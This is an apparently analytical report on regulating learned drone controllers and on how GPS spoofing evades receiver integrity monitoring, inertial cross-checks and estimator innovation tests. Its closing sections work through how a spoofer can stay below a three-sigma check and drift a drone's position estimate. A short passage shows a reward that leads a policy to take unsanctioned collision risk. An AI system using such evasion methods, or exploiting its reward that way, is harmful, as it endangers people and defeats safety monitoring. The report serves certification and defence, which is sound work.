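|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information without a user and without any link to a decision | Filtering sensor records in the background |
| 1 | AI assists a person, who decides | Suggesting a landing place to the pilot |
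| 2 | AI decides and acts under a person's oversight | Flying a route while a pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | AI acts with limited or no human intervention at the time | Delivering parcels out of sight |

Level 3 is divided into 3A, where a person can still step in, and 3B, where nobody can. The parcel drone probably belongs at 3A, because the depot can order it to land. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built a system that lets language models command drones. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, their paper on it, reports that EASA's own example of Level 3A is an operator supervising a fleet of unmanned aircraft.

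According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to EASA's newest draft, at Level 3A a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. This offers reasonable protection against a failing motor but almost none against stealthy GPS spoofing, which raises no alert.

### The W-shaped process and the operational design domain

For the learned part, EASA proposes learning assurance, in which developers plan and document activities that give confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required on new inputs. EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine vision for aircraft, and their *CoDANN II* (2021) outlines it.

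Conventional development follows a V. Engineers go down one side from requirements to code and come up the other from unit tests to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V, which turns the shape into a W:

1. The developers allocate requirements to the learned part.
2. They collect and prepare data, plan the training and train the model.
3. They verify the learning process and the trained model that came out of it.
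4. They implement the frozen model on the aircraft's processor.
5. They verify the implemented model and integrate it.
6. They check independently that the data and the learning were sound, and then verify the learned part against its original requirements.

The developers have a verified model at step 3, the middle peak of the W, before they convert it for the aircraft. If the converted model behaves differently, they know that the conversion, not the training, caused the difference.

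EASA replaces the missing link between requirements and parameters with the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the learned function should work. mefby reports that EASA calls it a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot explain why a parameter has its value, but can show that a command came from inside the declared conditions and that the model performed well there. Assurance therefore depends heavily on the declaration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers developers processes and formal notation for writing one.

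For the parcel drone, the domain might include wind up to 12 m/s, traffic closing at up to 50 m/s and gaps from 0 to 500 m. A monitor could check every input against these ranges in flight. In the encounter that led to the collision, the policy received "traffic 20 m west", and the monitor would have accepted this value because it was within range. The developer could add a condition that the position error stays below 3 m. That would be honest and worth doing, but a drone with no position source except GPS could not detect when it had left the domain.

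### Data, generalisation and robustness

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out detailed objectives for learning assurance. The data objectives require the developer to define what makes data complete, accurate and representative, and then to check that the data meet that definition. The training and test data must be independent of each other. If the parcel drone's training data contained no traffic approaching from behind, the developer should find that gap before a near miss occurs, by comparing the data with the operational design domain.

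The generalisation objective requires a measurable limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. An independent test set gives a simple one. Suppose testers draw 10,000 encounters at random from the operational design domain and the policy passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than about 3 encounters in 10,000. To claim fewer than 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, they need about 300,000 encounters without a failure, which are easy to run in a simulator.

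They cannot run the same calculation on the training data, because the training process selected this network for doing well on exactly those encounters. One correction allows for every network that training could have selected:

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in training + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

N is the number of possible networks, n is the number of independent training encounters, and ln 20 again gives 95% confidence. With 5,187 parameters of 32 bits each, ln N is about 115,000. For 10,000 encounters the square root is 2.4, which limits the failure rate to 240% and is therefore uninformative, since no failure rate can exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 575 million encounters. Theorists have derived tighter bounds, but a held-out test set remains more informative for most practical networks.

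The European Union funded MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year research project managed by EASA, to find workable methods. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied generalisation, the completeness of data and the robustness of models. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* fits the W-shaped process around the conventional V and the safety assessment. The project produced candidate methods, but an applicant still has to persuade EASA to accept one for a particular aircraft.

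All the test-set figures assume that encounters in service resemble those in the test. This may be true of weather and traffic, but an attacker who spoofs GPS signals has no reason to produce encounters like those in the test. An attacker who finds a situation in which the policy fails can create it on every flight, even if it would arise by chance only once in a million encounters.

The robustness objectives are more relevant. Developers must show that a small change in an input does not cause a large change in the output, and that the model behaves acceptably in adverse and unusual conditions. This is useful against ordinary GPS noise, because developers should know if a 1 m error can reverse the parcel drone's command. But in the parcel drone's encounter, spoofing did not change the policy's inputs, so a perfectly robust policy would have caused the same collision. The inputs did not match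 the real situation, and only a test that includes the receiver and the state estimator can reveal that mismatch.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) show both the potential and the limits of learning assurance for aircraft collision avoidance. A large table already gives the right advice in each situation, but it is too big for current avionics, so they trained networks to reproduce it and tested them on every entry. They stored corrections for the networks' errors in a smaller lookup table, which overrides the networks at those points. The networks were right on 99.65% of the entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones, and the corrections raised both to 100%. The horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for the full table.

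Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objectives on generalisation and requirements-based verification by construction, whatever network the developer picks. This is true for the grid points they checked, but the guarantee does not cover the continuous space between them, and their simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at a single speed. The method also requires a correct table to compare the network with, which is usually unavailable for a policy learned by trial and error. Even a network that copied the table perfectly would give bad advice if a GPS error placed the aircraft in the wrong row.

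### What EASA has proposed, and what is only a concept

EASA's concept papers provide guidance ahead of the rules, which it is developing under rulemaking task RMT.0742. That task also applies the European Union's AI Act to aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task's terms of reference, sets out a plan for a general framework with generic means of compliance, followed by changes to the regulations for each part of aviation. The planned amendments include changes to regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947, which govern drones and their operation.

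EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains only the general framework. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the model looks for patterns without answers. Reinforcement learning is to follow. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it limits how critical an AI system may be at first and forbids learning in service. Developers would retrain a model on the ground and release it through a controlled change process.

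The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety functions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, which is fair, but the existing standards do not work for neural networks. A rule that only people may decide would also exclude the parcel drone, which has to avoid traffic faster than anyone at the depot could react.

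EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 that would connect the framework to the drone regulations. It had apparently not appeared by September, when the agency's summary of its recent work listed only the first. Until EASA publishes it and the Commission adopts the result, a national authority assessing the parcel drone has no binding European rule on learned controllers.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which covers much more than the NPA. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, including operations with no person present. It is the first European guidance to cover a controller like the parcel drone's. Comments closed on 12 August.

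Widening the scope of learning assurance is not enough to cover reinforcement learning, because the method has no fixed set of examples to inspect. The policy generates its training data by flying in a simulator, and that data changes as the policy learns. According to mefby, EASA's draft therefore requires developers to show that training scenarios, as well as data, are correct, complete and representative. For the parcel drone, developers would have to justify the choice of encounters, winds and sensor errors in the simulator. If the simulator always gave the policy its exact position, the policy would never have trained on a GPS error, however many flights it made.

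The reward also needs scrutiny, because it determines how much collision risk the policy will accept in exchange for progress. Suppose the parcel drone's policy earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a collision. A shortcut that saves 20 m but carries a 1% chance of collision gains 20 points and loses 10 on average, so the policy learns to take it, even though nobody decided that this risk was acceptable. A reviewer who reads only the requirement to avoid collisions will miss this trade-off, which becomes clear from calculating the average reward. The final policy still needs independent tests, since a policy with a high average reward can still produce a few terrible flights.

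Issue 03 also describes how a Level 3 system might operate without a human watching it. Ramos Silva and Burke summarise the arrangement as an operational oversight system that monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. The oversight system must be independent of the AI in both function and technology. Applied strictly, this requirement would prevent a weakness of many simple monitors, which run separate software but rely on the same GPS position as the AI.

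The opening analysis includes a security assessment, and mefby reports that every applicant must complete the analysis in full, however low the risk. The process therefore covers deliberately false inputs from the start. The assessment's value depends on whether listing a threat such as spoofing leads to a requirement that somebody then tests.

Under EASA's draft guidance, a developer who shows that an AI makes operations safer overall could have the required assurance level reduced by one, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A collision-avoidance policy that prevents many accidents is an obvious candidate. But a policy that improves safety on average can still have a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a lower assurance level would mean less work spent looking for it. EASA is much stricter with large general-purpose models, such as language models, whose design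 the applicant cannot control. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft allows these models only up to level D, and they conclude that no safety claim for their own system could depend on the language model.

### ED-324, the industry standard

Regulators usually leave the details to industry standards. The same joint committee is writing the intended standard for machine learning, ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, and it leaves the existing standards in place. It adds a layer, the machine learning constituent, between system development under ARP4754B and software development under DO-178C. A constituent consists of one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs.

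The life cycle follows the W. Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify it. The result then goes through ordinary software or hardware development. Once the model is on its target processor, developers must check that it still performs as it did after training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they can do this only after integration, because testing pieces of software or hardware separately would not reveal a difference.

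The exclusions matter more for the parcel drone. SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue to supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service, and to assurance level C or lower. They leave out human factors and information security. A policy that learned to avoid traffic by trial and error is excluded because of its training method, and its failures may also be severe enough to require a level above C. Because security is excluded, a developer could follow the whole document without considering a forged signal. EUROCAE expects separate reports to fill some of these gaps, with one on information security by the end of 2026 and one on reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027. The reinforcement learning report will only analyse what is missing, so requirements would have to wait for a second issue of the standard.

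The first issue of ED-324 is late. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was still targeting 31 December 2025. By August 2025, after a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had also opened the draft to the public by then. Slides from a June 2026 workshop by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed publication for the end of the year. In December 2026, the committee's page still listed a draft, with a target of 31 December.

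| Document | Status | Scope | Covers the parcel drone's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2, mainly supervised learning | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning | No |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning | Yes |
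| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft, December 2026 | Supervised learning up to assurance level C | No |

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and leaves the detailed requirements to be developed through real projects. Applicants use the existing processes where these work; otherwise, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for that one product in an issue paper. The roadmap favours starting with low-criticality functions. It also treats unmanned aircraft as a good place to gain experience, because their accidents endanger fewer people.

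The best-documented project is a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, which recommends an efficient altitude to airline pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance at level D, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The network was just one component of a larger system, but the FAA granted no relief on that basis. This account may be generous, since it comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, but the approved issue paper is a precedent.

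A project like this gives the regulator real evidence before anyone writes a general rule. A committee that writes the rule first can spend years specifying documents that turn out to prove little. The FAA has raised this concern about ED-324, which it thinks focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. In meetings with industry, FAA staff have described properties that an applicant should measure on the deployed system, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and the completeness of the data. This emphasis is sound for a learned controller, because a policy can be unsafe even when its training is well documented.

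The FAA's definitions, however, count a model's output as intended behaviour if the input lies inside the operational design domain, and as unintended if it lies outside. The command that led the parcel drone into the other aircraft was a response to an ordinary input, so it would count as intended. An applicant could measure every listed property of the policy accurately and still fail to predict the collision.

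EASA's approach lets applicants read the objectives before they choose a network, a simulator or a sensor, while the design is still easy to change. All applicants face the same questions, including ones they would rather avoid, and a small drone company doesn't have to negotiate them from scratch. Issue papers help the next applicant much less because outsiders rarely see them. Regulators also learn little about how to approve a learned policy that steers the aircraft from approving an advisory system that the pilot can ignore. However, writing the framework first causes delay, and EASA risks fixing objectives before anyone has tried them on the systems that matter most.

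For the parcel drone, EASA's framework is more useful today than the FAA's, because a developer can already use the draft to specify the scenarios, the reward and the limits of the domain. The FAA's insistence on testing the finished product is a good corrective, if that product includes the receiver and the state estimator. Both authorities sit on the ED-324 committee, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want them to accept its standard jointly, as they accept DO-178C. Otherwise companies would have to produce two sets of evidence for one network.

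### What regulators have approved

No civil regulator appears to have certified a learned flight-control function based on evidence about how it learned. The precedents concern functions that inform a pilot. Besides the FAA's issue paper for Collins, EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) has provided a legal basis for individual projects since April 2022. A special condition sets requirements for features that the normal rules do not cover. EASA confirms in its AI roadmap that certification projects already apply the concept papers in this way.

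Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to go to a runway-overrun warning system and then a traffic-detection system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approval by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 summary, EASA still described AI that assists aircrew as under exploration and mentioned no approval.

Both authorities have limited learned components to low-criticality uses. EASA will not initially accept them at level A or B, and the Collins adviser is at level D. Researchers have gone one level higher, and Christensen and colleagues cite work on a network that reads runway signs as a demonstration that conventional processes can be extended to level C. The US Air Force has let learned agents fly its X-62A test jet since 2022, but with safety pilots on board and under military test authority, so the flights set no civil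 precedent.

An approved drone could still have a learned controller, since the FAA's durability and reliability process does not require the manufacturer to disclose publicly how it developed the software. This approval shows that the aircraft flew reliably under its test conditions, and GPS was accurate in most, if not all, of those conditions.

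## How aviation rules treat GPS interference and spoofing

Manufacturers fly their approval tests mostly with accurate GPS, so evidence about the effects of false positions has to come from work done under other parts of the rules. Aviation separates safety assessment, which covers equipment failures and design errors, from security assessment, which covers deliberate attacks. Spoofing falls under security, but the harm it causes depends on how the controller responds, which safety engineers normally assess.

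### Why an attack has no failure rate

A safety engineer treats a wrong position as a failure and estimates how often it will happen. Suppose a GPS receiver gives a wrong position without warning once in 100,000 flight hours. If the parcel drone carries two receivers that fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That is a tenth of the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition in large aeroplanes.

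A second GPS receiver adds very little protection against spoofing, because the spoofer's signal reaches both antennas. If one receiver is wrong, the other is almost certainly wrong by the same amount, so the rate of false positions is the rate of attacks. Nobody can measure that rate the way they measure motor wear. A depot may operate for 50,000 hours without an attack and then be attacked every evening because a neighbour who objects to the noise has bought a transmitter.

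Aviation's development standards were written without GPS interference and spoofing in mind. According to AFuzion's *DO-326A / ED-202A Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper*, ARP4754 and DO-178 left out security partly because the official safety guidance behind them does not include attacks in its definition of the events to consider.

Security engineers use the difficulty of an attack in place of the failure rate. They consider the equipment, knowledge and access an attacker needs, and how well the existing defences work. An easy attack that could kill someone is unacceptable even if nobody has tried it yet.

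Both disciplines can still leave out spoofing. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, states that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. Airliners were already routinely receiving spoofed signals when the report came out in July, so GAO evidently does not count spoofing as a cyberattack.

### The airworthiness security process

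Three pairs of standards describe how to protect an aircraft from attack. DO-326A/ED-202A sets out the process, DO-356A/ED-203A supplies methods, and DO-355/ED-204 covers aircraft in service. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts all three as a means of compliance and summarises the assessment that an applicant must do. For the parcel drone and false GPS signals, it might look like this:

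| Step | Result for the parcel drone |
|---|---|
| Describe the security environment | The operator controls the depot, but nobody controls radio transmissions along the 8 km route |
| Identify the assets | The position estimate, and everything that uses it: policy, geofence, return home |
| Identify the attack paths | From a transmitter through the antenna, receiver and state estimator to the policy |
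| Assess the safety consequences | The policy may turn towards a helicopter, which is catastrophic |
| Judge the threat, given existing defences | The civil codes are public, and the innovation check stops large jumps but not a slow drift |
| Accept the risk, or add a defence and reassess | Unacceptable, so add a position source that does not use satellites |

The learned controller matters most when the applicant assesses the consequences of a false GPS position. An analyst cannot grade the effect without knowing how the controller will respond, and for a neural network this requires tests or mathematical analysis. A careless analyst could write "drone leaves its route" and grade the effect as minor.

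EASA expects applicants to verify their defences by a combination of analysis, robustness testing, inspection and review. When necessary, they must also test the system as a potential adversary would. For the parcel drone, this would mean searching for the false position that makes the policy steer the drone closest to a collision, since random offsets might never include it.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the type of aircraft. EASA notes that a threat with a major safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. It gives no example for a drone.

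Applicants must also reassess security when new threats appear. Changing the aircraft can have the same effect as a new threat, because a retrained policy may respond dangerously to a false position that the old one tolerated. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (ED-202B), which replaced ED-202A in October 2024, improved the discussion of how to analyse the impact of changes. A developer who retrains the policy should therefore assess the consequences again, even if the receiver and estimator have not changed.

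### Are forged satellite signals inside the definition?

The process applies only to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The scope statement of ED-203A, which GlobalSpec reproduces, defines this as "human-initiated actions with the potential to affect the aircraft" by accessing, using, disrupting or modifying electronic information or interfaces without authorisation. The definition covers "the logical effects of external systems on aircraft systems" but excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming".

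The definition therefore excludes jamming by name, but spoofing appears on neither list. Spoofing is a logical effect of an external system, because it does harm through the signal's content, which the receiver decodes and uses as information, rather than through the signal's power, as jamming does. There is still a case for excluding spoofing, since a spoofer doesn't break into anything and only transmits radio waves towards an antenna that is open to everybody.

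Two other documents support this reading. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2014), the first edition of DO-356, expressly included the consequences of "malware and forged data". In its proposed cybersecurity rule, FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the agency lists "GPS and satellite-based augmentation system digital data" among the sources of vulnerability. (Augmentation systems broadcast corrections and warnings about GPS from additional satellites.)

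On the better reading, the definition covers forged satellite signals. An applicant could object that "digital data" means the message and not its time of arrival, which a spoofer can falsify without changing the message. A spoofer may also jam the receiver first so that it loses the real satellite signals, then send it false ones. Because the definition excludes jamming, an applicant who followed it literally would not have to examine the jamming that made the deception possible.

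The FAA used the same term in its criteria for Wing's Hummingbird, so Wing's duty to assess security risks probably covers spoofing. Jamming comes under the separate criterion on probable failures, which lists GPS. The 2024 proposal covers only transport aeroplanes, engines and propellers. In July 2026, GAO still described part of the FAA's certification process as "proposed". In Europe, EASA's *ED Decision 2020/006/R* (2020) added security provisions to the specifications for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, but it lists none for unmanned aircraft.

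### What a certified receiver has to show

GNSS receivers for airliners must meet minimum operational performance standards, which RTCA and EUROCAE write and regulators adopt through technical standard orders. The standards cover accuracy, availability, continuity and integrity. Integrity means the receiver warns the crew when its position estimate is too poor to use. For a basic instrument approach, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, requires a warning within 10 seconds if the horizontal error exceeds 556 m. The probability of such an error occurring without a warning must not exceed one in 10 million per hour.

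These limits are for aircraft that fly kilometres apart. The parcel drone collided because of a false shift of 30 m, which is well within the error allowed for a certified receiver.

Many receivers use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which relies on satellite signals alone (RTCA, *Terms of Reference Special Committee SC-159*, 2026). RAIM checks whether the signals agree. Four satellites, the minimum needed to calculate a position, are not enough for this check because any four distances produce an answer. A fifth lets the receiver detect a disagreement, and a sixth lets it identify and exclude the faulty satellite.

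The principle is easiest to see along a single line, with one satellite low in the west, one overhead and one low in the east. If the drone moves 30 m east, the western distance grows by 30 m, the eastern one shrinks by 30 m, and the overhead one stays the same. A clock error adds the same amount to all three. So for any true position and any clock error, west plus east minus twice overhead must equal zero. The table gives the change in each distance, in metres:

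| Situation | West | Overhead | East | West + east − 2 × overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern satellite faulty by 60 m | 0 | 0 | +60 | 60 |
| Spoofer moves the position 30 m east | +30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

The receiver detects the faulty satellite because no position fits all three distances, but it accepts the spoofer's signals because they all fit a false position.

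The same is true in three dimensions with any number of satellites. Let y be the list of measured distances, less the distances expected at some reference point. Let x be the position and clock error relative to that point, G the table of directions to the satellites, and e the small measurement errors. For shifts that are small compared with the distance to the satellites:

y = Gx + e, and therefore y + GΔ = G(x + Δ) + e

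A spoofer who adds GΔ to the distances moves the computed position by exactly Δ and leaves e unchanged. RAIM examines only what remains after the best fit, so a stricter threshold would not detect the spoofing. This design was reasonable because satellites fail rarely and usually one at a time, and nothing makes the faulty distance consistent with those from the other satellites.

RAIM can still detect a spoofer who replaces only some of the signals. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a page from an avionics manual, explains that this partial capture looks much like jamming. If a spoofer captures the receiver completely and isn't detected, the guidance can remain misleading for as long as the false signals last.

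### Testing a receiver against a false trajectory

Accelerometers and gyroscopes provide a check that does not depend on satellites. If GPS reports a sudden move east that the accelerometers did not measure, one of them is wrong. Appendix Q of DO-384, RTCA's standard for GPS-aided inertial systems, contains a spoofing test. The tester adds a false step in position, velocity or acceleration to the GPS measurements for 5 to 60 minutes and records whether the system detects it, keeps its own position estimate reliable, and recovers afterwards.

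Honeywell engineers ran this test on a monitor for the company's AH-2000 unit, using simulated flights at 380 locations across the northern hemisphere. They published the results in *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025). The monitor reliably detected position steps of 0.3 nautical miles, the same 556 m. For velocity steps lasting five minutes, the false velocity had to reach about 50 metres per second before the engineers could claim success with 99% confidence. For acceleration steps, they reached 93% in the worst case tested, short of the 99% they needed, and they presented this as a study of the monitor's limits.

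A false velocity of 50 metres per second is more than three times the parcel drone's cruising speed, and after five minutes it produces a position error of 15 km. The comparison is a little unfair, because Honeywell's monitor has to avoid false alarms on long flights, and a drone's tighter innovation check could well reject a sudden jump of 30 m. But the cheap inertial sensors in most drones drift faster, which makes slow spoofing harder to detect. The prescribed test uses straight and level flight and starts with a GPS outage of only 1 to 10 seconds. The engineers did not consider such a short outage fully realistic, and also tested longer ones.

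RTCA and EUROCAE are drafting spoofing requirements for ordinary receivers. The new edition of their main standard, DO-401A/ED-259B, will cover receivers that use two frequencies and both GPS and Galileo. RTCA's June 2026 plan includes interference detection and robustness to jamming and spoofing, and schedules publication for June 2027. According to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), receivers will also have to recover after leaving the affected area, which some do not do today. The existing edition dates from 2023, and regulators plan no technical standard order for it, according to *GNSS RFI* (2026), a presentation by Murphy, a Boeing engineer.

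A second new standard, due in September 2028, will replace much of the guesswork for inertial systems. It will define the spoofing threats and set performance standards for any claim to detect, mitigate or recover from them. It will also standardise an output that indicates a detected threat. On a drone, a simple monitor could use this output to take control away from a learned policy as soon as a threat is detected.

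RTCA also expects a standard in June 2027 for antennas that reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. Small drones will probably benefit less, since Sharifi and colleagues judge that these antennas are too large and use too much power for them. They also report that researchers have no standard benchmark for how well small drones resist jamming. Most small drones carry commercial receivers that no aviation authority has approved, so their makers need not follow any of these standards.

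### Signed signals

Galileo's signing service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellite sends its navigation message with a short code computed from the message and a secret key, then releases the key about half a minute later. A forger cannot compute the right code before the key is released, and receivers no longer accept codes made with that key afterwards. The receiver needs a rough clock of its own to know which keys are already public. It also has to wait about half a minute for the key before it can check a message, and the parcel drone flies 450 m in that time.

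The OSNMA signature prevents simple forgeries, but it covers only the satellite's orbit and clock data, not the signal's time of arrival, so an attacker can still record genuine signed signals and rebroadcast them late. A simple repeater makes every nearby receiver compute the position of the repeater's antenna. Moving the parcel drone 30 m in a chosen direction is also possible but takes more skill, because the attacker must separate the satellites' signals and give each its own delay, with differences of around a ten-millionth of a second.

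The receiver standard DO-401A/ED-259B will include requirements for Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets receivers check that navigation data came from Galileo. GPS has no equivalent for civil users. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in April that the FAA was still working with the Departments of Defense and Transportation on a technical approach and a plan. A drone that combines authenticated Galileo data with unauthenticated GPS data is protected only if its software prioritizes the Galileo data when the two disagree.

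### Guidance written for crews

While these standards are being prepared, regulators rely on pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin revised on 3 July, reports that interference has become more severe and sophisticated. Its recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA does not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive. The bulletin is addressed to air operators and manufacturers, among others, but does not mention unmanned aircraft.

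The FAA wrote its *GNSS Interference Resource Guide* for US operators and pilots, according to the guide's opening, which is reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). Beauchamp notes in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*, a notice to owners of Bombardier jets, that the guide is neither formal policy nor regulation. ICAO's policy is an Assembly resolution that member states updated in 2025. It favours combining several kinds of navigation sensor in the long term. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic service providers, has published a guide for them, *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), which describes a rapid rise in deliberate interference since late 2023.

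Most of the practical advice has no direct counterpart on a delivery drone:

| Advice to airline crews | Situation on the parcel drone |
|---|---|
| Compare the GPS position with ground beacons | It carries no receiver for them |
| Compare GPS time with another clock | Possible, if the designer adds a clock and a check |
| Look for an odd difference between ground speed and airspeed | Most drones with rotors have no airspeed sensor |
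| Ask air traffic control for headings | Controllers rarely see or speak to a small drone |
| Report the event afterwards | The operator may never learn that it happened |

A beacon receiver would not help much. According to Lawrence, coverage from the American backup network starts at 5,000 feet above the ground, and the Hummingbird, for instance, stays below 400 feet.

EASA's decision not to declare an unsafe condition is easier to defend for an airliner, which has a crew, high-quality inertial sensors and air traffic controllers watching on radar. Even for an airliner, the safety margin is uncertain. According to Murphy's diagram of an airliner's systems, false signals can cause misleading guidance without any warning to the crew. Several systems compare GPS with other sensors, but their designers intended these checks for signal failures, and Murphy describes their effectiveness as "unquantified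 for spoofing". An airliner's crew can at least doubt the displayed position, but the parcel drone's policy can allow for a false one only if its designers trained it to or gave it another input to compare.

The joint plan from EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, follows this order of priorities. Its actions for the next three years are mostly about procedures, training, radio phrases and monitoring tools. Work on aircraft that detect, report and recover from spoofing by themselves is planned for after 2030. The plan also includes a 2026 task on how the threat may evolve, including towards targeted spoofing, which would matter a great deal to drone operators. Most spoofing that airliners encounter today is a side effect of nearby conflicts, but an attacker targeting a delivery drone could adapt the false signals to it.

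### Who has to show that the controller tolerates a false position

The duties are spread over many documents, and several of them are still drafts:

| Rule or standard | Who provides evidence | Evidence about false positions | Application to the parcel drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current receiver standards | Receiver maker | Detection of faulty satellites | Only with a certified receiver |
| DO-384, Appendix Q | Maker of the inertial system | Detection of a false trajectory of a stated size | Only with a certified inertial system |
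| FAA special-class criteria | Applicant for the type certificate | Assessment of security risks, by a method agreed privately | If the maker seeks a type certificate |
| AMC 20-42 | Applicant for an EASA certificate | Assessment of attack paths and consequences | In practice, only at SAIL V or VI |
| SORA at SAIL III | Operator | Declaration that satellite navigation is adequate | Yes |
| Proposed Part 108 | Operator and manufacturer | Cybersecurity measures, with standards still to come | Not in force |
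| EASA's draft learning assurance | Developer of the learned part | Security assessment during the opening analysis | Not binding |
| Draft ED-324 | Developer of the learned part | None, because security is excluded | Excluded by its training method |

Receiver makers' evidence covers the system only up to the receiver's output, while the evidence in ED-324 covers it only from the learned component's input onward. To cover the gap, someone has to pass a false position that the receiver would accept through the state estimator and check what the policy commands. No rule in force explicitly assigns that task.

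The security assessment comes closest to requiring a test of the learned controller with false positions, because an applicant cannot honestly grade the consequences of spoofing without one. In the United States, manufacturers seeking a type certificate must do this assessment, but few have applied for one. In Europe, the parcel drone at SAIL III needs no design certificate, so its maker does not have to submit an assessment. The operator declares that satellite navigation is good enough for the route, and can do so truthfully even if nobody has tested how the controller responds to a false position.

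## Evidence from mathematical analysis and proof

An engineer can do much of the analysis on paper, tracing a false position through the state estimator to the policy's command. A proof covers every false position that fits its assumptions, while tests and simulations cover only the ones somebody tried. This broader coverage is valuable when an attacker will look for the worst false position.

### How far a spoofer can move the estimate

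Along one axis, the innovation (the GNSS reading minus the estimator's prediction) has the variance

S = P + R

with P and R as in the formula for K. Before using a reading, the estimator compares the innovation with its expected size, for example:

accept the reading if innovation² / S ≤ 9

This three-sigma test rejects innovations larger than three standard deviations, which genuine readings produce about once in 370. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to set the limit for any chosen false-alarm rate and any number of axes. PX4 uses the same idea with a rescaled ratio and ignores a reading when the ratio exceeds 1, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025).

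In honest flight, each reading removes part of any existing error. If K is 0.1, a tenth of the error disappears each time. A spoofer who controls the innovation takes this correction away. Along one axis, Murguia and Ruths' equation for the attacked system becomes

new error = old error + K × b + noise

where b is the innovation that the spoofer has chosen. Nothing shrinks the old error, so the steps add up, and with f readings a second the estimate drifts at K × b × f metres per second. The false position has to keep moving to stay b metres ahead of the prediction. Murguia and Ruths assume an attacker who knows the estimator perfectly and can see the genuine measurements. Few spoofers could manage that, so the results are worst cases.

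An idealised example has one axis, independent errors, an innovation standard deviation of 2 m, a filter gain K of 0.1 and five readings a second. A spoofer who holds the innovation at 2 m passes the three-sigma test, whose limit is 6 m, and moves the position estimate by 1 m every second.

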